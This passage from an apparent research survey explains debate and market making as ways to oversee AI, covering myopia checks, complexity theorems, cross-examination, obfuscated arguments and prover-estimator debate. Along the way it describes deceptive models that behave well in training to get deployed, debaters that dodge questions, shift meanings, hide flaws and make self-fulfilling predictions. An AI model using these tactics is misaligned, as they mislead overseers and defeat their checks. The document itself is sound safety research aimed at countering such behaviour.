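The other reason is to prevent a more serious kind of deception, in which a model behaves well during training so that its developers will deploy it, and then pursues a different goal. To do this, the model has to plan ahead. A debater has to plan several moves ahead within a debate, so an inspector would have to check that its planning stops when the debate ends. In market making, neither model needs to plan beyond its current step, so the inspector would only have to find out whether a model plans ahead at all, which Hubinger suspects is easier. He proposes that the judge, with the predictor's help, estimate how likely each model is to be planning ahead and add that estimate to the model's penalty.

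Training each step on its own reward does not guarantee that a model is myopic in the sense Hubinger needs. Shah pointed out that the adversary that reveals random coins earns a positive reward in every step, so it needn't sacrifice any reward now for more later. Hubinger explained that a myopic adversary must also take the predictor as given and ignore how its own habits influenced the predictor's training. When Shah asked how to train such a model, Hubinger replied that ordinary training with a separate reward for each step was a good start, since it would not encourage planning. The guarantee would have to come from additional inspection, and he said it was "still pretty unknown" whether this would work. Shah guessed that in the coin example the predictor would not learn to tell the truth even with unlimited data and computing power.

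The predictor may not be myopic either. Hubinger notes that a prediction can affect whether it comes true, so a predictor might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. His method for adding up lists makes this easier, because the judge sees the predictor's answers as evidence. Citing those answers gives market making much of its power, but it also lets the predictor influence the verdict it is supposed to forecast.

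### Paying for better decisions

An agent rewarded for a single change in the judge's opinion has a reason to leave out context. In an example from *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), the judge thinks an event has a 10% chance. The agent knows a fact that would raise her estimate to 40%, and a qualification that would then lower it to 20%. The agent moves her estimate by 30 percentage points if it mentions only the fact, but by only 10 if it mentions both. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the fact alone also looks about seven times as valuable to her as the two together.

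Market making handles this with another round, in which the adversary earns 0.2 for supplying the qualification. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend the idea to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of one AI model speak in turn, and after each message the judge notes what she would do. At the end, she uses everything she has heard to estimate how much each message improved her decision. The agent that sent the message receives that amount as its score, minus a penalty for sending it. Unlike Hubinger's adversary, an agent loses points if it moves the judge toward what she later considers a worse decision.

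If the judge updates her beliefs correctly, then in equilibrium the first copy gives a message that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others say nothing. Among all such messages, the first copy chooses the one that, on its own, looks most valuable to the judge.

This message may not be the best one. Suppose the judge prefers option A, but B is better by one point. An argument that takes few points to make shows that B is better, a reply that takes equally few seems to refute it, and answering that reply takes 100 points. The first copy predicts the refutation and predicts that nobody will spend 100 points to answer it, so it doesn't make the argument and the judge chooses A. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss can't exceed some measure of the points needed to defend the right answer, but they haven't yet.

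### Market making among language models

Experiments on market making have so far not trained the models. Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a 2024 course project, showed that freely available language models could play the two roles, but it did not implement the training steps.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test with models from the GPT, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. In each trial, the same model played both the predictor and an adversary called the trader. The predictor gave a claim, its reasoning and a number from 0 to 1. The trader then wrote one sentence meant to move that number as far as possible, and the predictor answered again. The trial ended after ten answers, or when the last three numbers were within 0.2 of one another.

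The questions came from five sets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples contains everyday moral dilemmas, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge. The other two are the commonsense and justice parts of ETHICS, a set of moral questions. Gho and colleagues compared the predictor's final answer with its first answer. The table shows the average change in accuracy for each family.

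| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS commonsense | ETHICS justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7% | +1.2% | +1.0% | +1.8% | −0.3% |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1% | +6.1% | +6.7% | +6.0% | +10.0% |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0% | +1.1% | +0.9% | +0.7% | −0.9% |

(Gho and colleagues give −1.0% for the GPT models on the justice questions, but this average seems to leave out GPT-4.1 nano.)

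Individual results varied widely around the averages. Qwen3 14B gained 20% on the justice questions, and Llama 70B gained 17% on TruthfulQA but lost accuracy on both parts of ETHICS. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, including eight of the ten for the two open GPT models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models gain most because they can use the arguments and are still uncertain enough to change their answers.

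A model's first answer is a weak baseline because the final answer comes after as many as nine more attempts. Some of the gain might have appeared if the model had reconsidered its answer without a trader. Gho and colleagues also claim an advantage of up to 8% over debate, but they don't give the debate scores behind it.

The system resembles Hubinger's proposal mainly in the way the two models take turns. Nobody trained the predictor to anticipate arguments, so it has to go through the exchange again for every question. It also gives its own opinion instead of forecasting a judge's, and Gho and colleagues scored it against known answers. Their stopping rule is also loose enough that estimates of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.6 would count as settled, even though the answer changed from no to yes.

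The experiments also provide little evidence about deceptive agents. The trader had no reward to pursue and was instructed not to make up information. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith from both models and did not explore how well the method resists deception.

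## Debate as a game that honesty can win

The debate game of Irving and colleagues relies on Shah's point that debate can settle a large question through a single line of disagreement. In this zero-sum game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

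In the paper's example, the judge asks where she should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one agent resigns because it doesn't believe another statement would change the judge's mind. It doesn't stop when the judge feels sure, because she may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned her passport.

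Each agent gives only its best reply to the last statement, rather than listing everything that matters, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February. If Alice had answered "Bali" by suggesting Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have admitted that Alaska was not the best answer.

### Checking one path

Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting primes. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

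| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge has checked four additions and one number, whereas the full tree contains 31 claims: one about the whole range, two about its halves, and so on down to the 16 single numbers.

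One path is enough, as in the dispute about trees, because a wrong total must have at least one wrong half, so Bob can always follow the error down. If Alice starts with the true total of six, she can give the true count at every step, and Bob can't reach a false claim whichever path he takes. The method depends on Bob choosing the path well. If only one of Alice's 16 numbers were false and the judge picked one at random, she would have a 1 in 16 chance of finding it.

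### P, NP and PSPACE

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the question, *n*. A problem is in *P* if that number grows no faster than a polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*³. For *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, far more steps than any computer could take.

A problem is in *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomially many steps, even if finding one might take much longer. An example is deciding whether some route through 100 cities is shorter than a given distance, since anyone who has the route can check it by adding up its length.

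A problem is in *PSPACE* if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE, since a computer can test the numbers one at a time and remember only the running total. Perfect play in Go is also in PSPACE if the number of turns is limited. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than NP and that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved either.

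Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and ask what it can decide as the agents make more statements. In the table, ∃*x* means "there is a statement *x*" and ∀*y* means "for every statement *y*".

| Who speaks | When the answer is yes | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge can see it herself | P |
| Alice | ∃*x* that proves it to the judge | NP |
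| Alice, then Bob | ∃*x* that convinces her ∀*y* Bob could reply | A class called Σ₂P, which contains NP |
| Both in turn, for polynomially many statements | ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* … that convinces her | PSPACE |

The last row is their main theorem. The proof is short because it uses a standard result that any PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of alternating ∃ and ∀ quantifiers, ending in a condition the judge can check. Alice makes the ∃ choices and Bob makes the ∀ choices. If the answer is yes, Alice has a winning reply to anything Bob says, and if the answer is no, Bob has a winning reply to anything Alice says. So with perfect play, whoever defends the right answer wins.

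Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect practical training methods to produce agents that can solve everything in PSPACE. They still see it as a reason to hope that a judge's limits need not restrict what the agents can learn.

### What the theorem assumes

The debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob could expose Alice only because he knew which half of each range was wrong, and finding that out takes far more computation as the numbers grow. The best known method of counting the primes up to 2ⁿ takes about 2^(n/2) steps. For *n* = 200, the judge would only need to do 200 additions and test one number, but Bob would need about 10³⁰ steps. If he guesses instead, he will probably end up in a part of the tree where everything Alice says is true.

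For honesty to win, the judge must be right about the small claims where an argument ends, called its leaves, and about each step above them, such as whether two counts add up to a third. If she makes a predictable mistake, a dishonest agent can steer the argument toward it. The agents must also be able to show her the evidence. As Irving and colleagues point out, two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if neither can reveal the coin.

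Debate also assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the formal game, this follows from the other two premises, because Bob can always find the false leaf and the judge can always recognise it. Real agents and judges can't always do so, so the assumption needs separate support, and it could hold for arithmetic but fail for politics.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. She can then accept any claim both debaters accept, and look for a single lie instead of weighing two whole arguments. The assumption may be false, but they argue that this doesn't affect the equilibrium, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this instruction, the best strategy is honest. A false assumption could still matter in training, where both debaters may start out dishonest and the judge may not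 reliably reward the one that lies less.

### Questioning a saved copy

At OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles under rules like these. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what they meant by a word when it suited them, so the researchers made the format stricter. In each round, both debaters support their answers with a few short claims and object to each other's claims. The next round is about one disputed objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

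This format makes ambiguity more dangerous, because each round covers only a small piece of the argument. In one of their examples, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are actually four. She says that three of them are no greater than 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, she has counted nothing twice, but the second count is wrong. She can choose whichever meaning defends the part her opponent attacks.

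*Cross-examination*, which Hubinger also used in market making, stops this. The opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose a convenient meaning. If it says "between" excludes 5, the opponent attacks the count, and if it says 5 is included, he attacks the addition. If its answers differ when he repeats the question, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a debater quotes to her.

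Cross-examination also makes the formal game more powerful. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a very long computation. As with the primes, Alice states what is in the computer's memory halfway through, and Bob disputes one half. But if the memory is too large for the judge to read, Alice can only describe it vaguely, and she can change what she means depending on which half Bob attacks. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate about one bit of memory at a time. Alice then has to decide on every detail in advance or contradict herself.

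With this rule, debate can decide every problem in *NEXP*, a class of problems whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. But the debaters still need unlimited computing power.

Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium when cross-examination is allowed. A dishonest debater wants to give answers that its opponent can't predict, but the opponent is a copy of the same model, and the debater's own saved copies have to agree with one another without a secret way to coordinate. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose if they make different moves. They worried that training might be unstable as a result.

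### Paying to continue

A debate also needs a way to choose which claim to discuss next. If a randomly picked debater chooses, a dishonest one can return to the same question whenever it is picked, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can check. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 report, Barnes and Christiano solve this by charging debaters for the choice.

After each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, it gives up the points and chooses the next claim. If both will, one of them is picked at random.

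The payment is a wager on what the judge would conclude. Suppose winning is worth 10 points more than stopping now, and each step costs 1 point (both numbers are made up). A debater that needs *d* more steps, and has a chance *q* of winning at the end of them, expects to gain

10*q* − *d*

by continuing. Bob made four choices in the dispute about primes. He would have paid 4 points to win 10, so he would have gone ahead. If he had thought he had only a 30% chance of winning, he would have stopped.

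Circular arguments are a poor strategy. Suppose Alice uses the one from Shah's example, in which 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2 support each other. Bob says that the answer is 7 and doesn't spend points to examine her argument. If Alice doesn't spend points either, the judge trusts neither answer, because the judge accepts a claim only if both debaters agree on it or one of them has proved it. If Alice spends points to continue, she loses one each time round the circle and never reaches a claim that the judge can check. Meanwhile, Bob can win by spending points to pursue his own argument, which ends after a few steps of counting.

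An argument that goes on forever without repeating itself fails in the same way. Bob doesn't have to find the circle or explain it to the judge, as long as he avoids paying for the circular argument.

In Christiano's betting scheme, Judy hears the tree experts only if both of them stake enough. In this game, one debater can buy the next step alone, so a liar can't avoid scrutiny by refusing to bet. But the price has to be low enough for long honest arguments. At 1 point per step, Bob would spend 60 points to win a 60-step dispute and receive only 10 for winning, so he would lose 50 overall. For him to profit, the price would have to be below a sixth of a point per step.

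Barnes and Christiano also had to change how they scored debaters who disagree about a probability. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely to be true, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater will look slightly more accurate 98% of the time, so a debater that wants only to win as often as possible will exaggerate. With a logarithmic scoring rule, the honest debater scores about 0.02 points less than the dishonest one when the claim is true but 5.3 points more when it is false, which puts it ahead by about 0.09 points on average.

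### Making it worthwhile to concede

In a zero-sum game, a losing debater has little reason to concede, since one more misleading reply might still win. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, alignment researcher Abram Demski tried to change this with unequal scores. The judge evaluates each reply as it arrives. If the reply seems to defeat the previous statement, the agent that made it gains 1 point and the other agent loses 2. An agent that concedes or says something unconvincing scores nothing for that turn. The debate may end at random after each turn.

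In his example, someone asks what to do with $100. The first agent suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second agent gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first agent replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first agent gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second agent then concedes, and both finish with −1.

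The larger penalty is meant to stop an agent from answering an honest refutation with a lie. Let *p* be the chance that the debate ends right after the lie, and suppose that the other agent exposes it otherwise. If being refuted cost only 1 point, the liar would expect

1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*,

which is always positive. With a penalty of 2, it expects

1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

If *p* is 10%, this is −0.8, and it does better to concede.

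Demski assumes that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation that shows the judge why the argument is bad. If the other agent will always find and use the defeater, honesty is an equilibrium.

Shah objected that the penalty can also silence the honest agent. The scheme is useful only if a dishonest agent can usually find a convincing reply, even to the truth. But then the first agent can open with a lie. The second agent gains 1 point if it refutes the lie, but loses 2 if the first agent then convinces the judge with another lie. If the first agent is more than 50% likely to succeed, the second should concede immediately, and the judge will never hear the refutation, as it would have in an ordinary zero-sum debate.

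Shah also argued that if every argument has a convincing counterargument, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because honest and dishonest statements look the same within the game. If liars eventually run out of replies and the debate is long enough, honesty already wins under zero-sum scoring. Unequal scores therefore cannot help in the first case and are not needed in the second.

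Demski conceded that he had given little argument for unequal scores, and that they would help only under strange assumptions that made debate look hopeless anyway. He still thought lies might be harder to find than honest replies during training, even if both exist. This would be a reason to trust the training process, but not the equilibrium.

Shah also gave up a claim. He had argued that Demski's assumptions implied a form of *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that every correct answer has a tree of small claims that a person can check. Demski asked what the tree would look like for the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. The answer "fish" might be true, but no argument could establish it. Shah agreed that his claim didn't hold if "correct" simply meant true, and that their main disagreement had little to do with factored cognition.

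They also found a gap in the usual argument for debate. Shah had reasoned that if the honest agent has a finite tree of claims, its opponent must attack one of them, and each attack brings the debate closer to a leaf. Demski replied that the opponent might ignore the tree and offer its own argument, such as that 2 + 2 is 5 because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 is one less. The debate could follow this argument forever and never reach the honest agent's evidence. Shah suggested exploring both arguments, which would take twice as long.

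### Honest agents with limited computing power

The most serious practical problem with the 2018 theorem is that an honest agent may need an unrealistic amount of computing. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates that an honest agent can win with a realistic amount, even if its opponent has unlimited computing. They call this *doubly-efficient debate* because both the honest agent and the judge can work efficiently.

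The protocol starts from a task that a person could check in full with enough time, such as reading a long contract for mistakes. The check takes *T* steps, some of which are questions for a human. One agent, Alice, writes out every step and its result. The other, Bob, names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Either agent may cross-examine the other.

An honest Alice has to do the full check, and an honest Bob has to do it too so that he can compare the results. If the check takes *T* steps, each of them needs about *T* log *T*, which is only slightly more. The judge answers a constant number of questions, as many for a ten-page contract as for a thousand-page one. The agents can answer the questions that need human judgment during the check because they have learned to predict what people would say.

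Alice may also propose the solution herself. If she can write an argument for it that a person could check with enough time, the two agents can debate in the same way whether the argument would pass that check.

The judge needs two competing agents because her judgement is a black box, with no code to examine. In the usual theory, one untrusted prover can convince a much weaker checker of any true answer to a PSPACE problem, but those proofs depend on examining the code of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems about single provers are false when a computation can consult a black box, or oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops efficient single-prover protocols for computations that consult an oracle, so competition may not always be necessary.

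### When people disagree

People don't all give the same answers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let each question have a probability of being answered yes. This creates a new way to cheat. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, and we approve it only if raters accept every one. The true chance of acceptance is 99.8% for each step, but Alice says it is 99.9%. Nobody could detect the difference by asking a few people. Yet her figures imply a 37% chance that all 1,000 steps pass, when the true chance is 14%.

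The theorem therefore requires the task to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if every answer's probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of a final yes changes by less than *K* times that amount. In the example, a change of 0.001 per step changed the result by 0.23, so *K* is at least 230. If we instead approved the plan with a probability equal to the average acceptance rate of its steps, the result would change by only 0.001, and *K* would be about 1. A small *K* means that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors in many judgements.

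The debate goes through the task one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability of a yes at this step.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine whether this step counts as a yes, using Alice's odds. Neither agent can control the result alone.
3. Bob lets the step pass, or stops the debate because he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If he stops it, the judge puts that one question to raters many times. Alice wins if their answers match her probability closely enough, and Bob wins otherwise. If he never stops the debate, its final result stands.

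Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob stops the debate. If close to 75% of the raters see the flaw, Alice wins, and nobody has to check her decisions about any other study.

The raters' answers have to be accurate enough to expose an error of about 1/(150*K*). Alice can make smaller errors at every step without being caught, but the Lipschitz condition limits their total effect to about 1/150. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and the judge can repeat the debate to be more certain.

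The number of answers the judge must give grows with *K*², not with the length of the task. Even with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to settle one dispute. A version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer has different constants, and a practical version would need far better ones. On a very long task of *T* steps, the method can save judgements only if *K* is well below √*T*, which is about 32 for 1,000 steps, so it would not save any on the plan that needs every step to pass.

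The method allows for raters who disagree, but not for mistakes that most of them share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that answers some questions wrongly. They also assume that agents can predict human judgements very accurately, and acknowledge that this may overestimate the agents' abilities.

The honest agent must also be able to produce an argument that a person could check from beginning to end. An expert system might know an answer from patterns it learned through experience, even though an argument that a layperson could follow would be too long to write. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in *MA*, a version of NP in which the checker may use randomness and make occasional mistakes. For conclusions outside MA, a dishonest debater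 may be able to give an obfuscated argument, whose flaw nobody can locate.

### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues ask how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two yes-or-no inputs into one output.

Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads the number of that gate, then its output and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit. Numbering *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits, so she reads

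log₂ *s* + 3

bits in total. For a circuit with 1,024 gates, this is 13 bits. For one with a trillion gates, it is about 43. Most of these bits only tell her where to look, and she always checks a single gate.

The same method shortens the 2018 debates, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and runs an algorithm to pick the winner. Instead, Alice can run the algorithm for the judge and write down each step, and Bob can point to a mistake. The judge can then decide any PSPACE problem by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*. Conversely, any problem she can decide by reading so few bits is in PSPACE, if the computer solving it may also use a short table of advice for each input size.

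She can't do much better. Each bit she reads sends her to one of two places next, so a debate in which she reads *ℓ* bits can depend on at most 2^*ℓ* places. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, she has to read at least 20. Choosing at random where to look would save her only about three bits.

For a million-bit input, a judge needs at least 20 queries if the answer depends on every bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 are enough however complex the problem is. This is slightly too strong, because their own upper limit rises with the size of the circuit that the judge has to check. Even so, the limit for a circuit with a trillion gates is only 43 bits.

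The count leaves out the agents' work. For an ordinary circuit, honest agents only have to run it, but for the hardest problems in PSPACE they again need unlimited computing power. The count also holds only if the judge never errs and the computation involves no human judgements, whereas a single uncertain judgement could require millions of answers in the 2023 protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both limits as open problems, along with whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

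## Flaws that cannot be found, and arguments that tolerate error

Bob won the dispute about primes because he always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. But an agent can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. In an *obfuscated argument*, both agents know there is a flaw, but the argument is too long to check in full and neither can find the flaw with reasonable effort. Bob still has to choose which part to attack, so he can only guess.

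Barnes and colleagues met this problem in a debate about whether one of two pipes would squirt water farther than the other. Elizabeth Barnes played both sides. She was fairly sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where water flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt farther. As the honest debater, she believed this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault. The perpetual motion argument might still have persuaded a judge, but the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments instead of deciding one small claim.

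In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

### How to hide a flaw from yourself

Their recipe is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, *F*. She picks another statement, *A*, that she thinks is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

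- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

The claims *A* and "if *A*, then *F*" together imply *F*. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the claims is false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false. If *A* is false, only the first claim is false, because logicians count "if *A*, then *F*" as true whenever *A* is false. Bob can work this out too, but he doesn't know whether *A* is true, so he attacks the wrong claim half the time.

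Alice can defend either claim by splitting it in the same way. To defend *A*, she picks a new statement, *B*, and makes two claims. The first is that *B* implies *A*, and the second is that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. After ten rounds, the full argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom, and exactly one of them is false. Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, even though he has known from the beginning that Alice is wrong.

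In an ordinary debate, Alice would choose statements that sound like an honest debater's and would help her case if true. After enough rounds, either she is defending something true, or she has collected enough false assumptions to easily defend a false conclusion.

Counting has the same weakness when the agents can't count everything. Suppose Alice and Bob can count the trees in a small plot exactly, but can only estimate larger areas. They happen to know the true total for one forest of 1,024 plots, and Alice overstates it by eight. Each time she splits an area in half, she spreads the extra trees evenly. Bob can't tell which half is further off, so he picks at random. If only eight plots have a wrong count, he has less than a 1% chance of reaching one of them.

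### Why the judge cannot simply reject them

Bob could tell the judge that the argument contains a flaw but that he can't find it. If the judge accepted this objection, a dishonest Bob could use it against any long, true argument. Honest arguments can also be long, and one mistake can ruin them. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about their physics questions and already had about 30 claims in each. In one, the agents never disagreed about a claim at the bottom of the argument by more than the difference between 96% and nearly 100%. To side with the honest agent, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

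So the judge sees much the same thing whether or not Alice is honest. Alice vouches for a complicated argument, and Bob says it probably goes wrong somewhere. The steps the judge checks are all correct if Alice is honest, and almost all correct if she isn't.

Some dishonest arguments are easier to distinguish from honest ones. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose factors nobody knows, although a quick test shows that it has some. Alice could claim that it has no factors below some number *X* and none above it. If Bob could always tell which claim was false, he could factor the number. But he can instead prove that the test works, and the judge might see that a mistake in this proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If nobody has found one, she could treat that as evidence for the proof. Barnes and Christiano found no comparable way to identify the dishonest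 physics arguments.

Agents could avoid the problem by writing everything out and checking it, as in doubly-efficient debate. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, points out that an AI system's reasoning may be short while the version a human could judge is far too long for it to write. The agents then have to expand only the parts they disagree about, so Bob again has to know where to look for the flaw.

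### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each is to be true, and Alice earns points by showing that he is wrong. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, she can't reliably show that his estimates are wrong.

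Similarly, a code reviewer who receives one enormous function can be confident that it contains bugs without being able to point to any. The reviewer can say so and ask for tests, and the programmer must then provide enough evidence that the code works.

The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error, which three new co-authors found and fixed. In the version of July 2026, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate with *d* levels goes as follows:

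1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then produces yes or no with Bob's probability, and Alice receives an opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
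4. A second draw uses these probabilities to decide which sub-claims count as true, and an agreed rule turns the result into a yes or no for the original claim. This tests whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his earlier one.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they return to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. After *d* levels, the judge answers the remaining sub-claim, and her answer takes the place of the draw.

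At level *k*, counting down from *d* to 0, Alice receives

*ρ*^(−*k*) × *a* × (*v* − *p*).

Here *p* is the probability Bob gave earlier, and *v* is 1 if the draw or the judge's answer is yes and 0 otherwise. Alice's accusation, *a*, is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The opening reward is *ρ*^(−*d*−1), where *ρ* (rho) is at least 1, so the stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* at each level and are highest when the judge answers. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

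Suppose *ρ* is 2 and there is one level (all the numbers are made up). Alice truthfully says that a program works and supports this with three sound tests, of which two are enough to establish it. The table shows her average payoff.

| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | Consistency check | Judge's answer | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the program, 100% for each test | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
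| 20% for the program, 100% for each test | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20% for the program, 47% for each test | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

If Bob lies about the program, he saves 0.20 on the opening reward. But he must then either contradict himself and lose at the consistency check, or lie about the tests too and lose to the judge. Either way, he does worse than if he had been honest.

### Stability

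This works only if Bob can't make a large lie about the program look like small errors about the tests. Suppose Alice had instead relied on ten tests, all of which had to be sound. Bob could say that exactly one of them is unsound and that he has no idea which. His estimates would then be 0% for the program and 90% for each test, which are consistent. Alice gets nothing from the opening reward or the consistency check. The judge confirms that the test Alice picked is sound, but Bob's estimate for it was only 10 points off, so Alice earns 0.10 instead of 0.25.

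An argument is *ρ-stable* if small errors in its sub-claims can cause only limited error in its conclusion. More precisely, if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*, however those errors combine.

The words "in whatever combination" matter because errors can be correlated. If each of the three tests is independently unsound with probability 10%, at least two are unsound only 2.8% of the time. But if errors always come in pairs, this can happen 15% of the time, so the argument from three tests is 1.5-stable. The argument from ten tests is only 10-stable, because an error in any one of them overturns it. The mistake in the first version of the paper came from defining stability by the conditional probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it.

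Now suppose the program doesn't work and Alice is the one lying. One of her ten tests is unsound, and neither agent knows which. Bob says exactly what he said before, but this time he is honest. Alice picks a test and says 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and otherwise she loses 0.9, so on average she earns nothing.

Bob's objection therefore takes away most of Alice's reward when her fragile argument is true, and all of it when the argument is false. With more levels, her reward for a true but fragile argument also shrinks toward zero. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The judge may miss a correct answer because Alice can't find a stable argument for it, but Alice still can't profit from a wrong answer.

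### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts:

- *Completeness.* If Alice knows the answer to every sub-claim and her argument is *ρ*-stable at every level, she can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average against any Bob.
- *Soundness.* For every Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions that she answers correctly, plus a small allowance, *η*. This is true whether or not her arguments are stable.

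In the example, an honest Alice can earn 0.25 per question, while an Alice who is right 80% of the time can earn at most 0.20 plus *η*. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. A developer could also estimate her accuracy from her average payoff, if Bob was playing well.

The proof constructs Bob by correcting him repeatedly. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice can tell his probabilities from the truth on average, the proof adjusts them to remove the difference she found. Each adjustment brings him closer to the truth, so after a limited number of them she has nothing left to exploit.

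Nobody could carry out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and that he needs to consult copies of Alice only a limited number of times. That number grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that *q* is a small constant.

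They also prove that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first, she answers more than 1 − 5*ε* of the questions correctly, which is more than 95% if *ε* is 1%. But for that *ε*, with *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the theorem applies only if her arguments are unstable on at most one question in 25,600 and she is ignorant of some sub-claim on at most the same fraction of questions.

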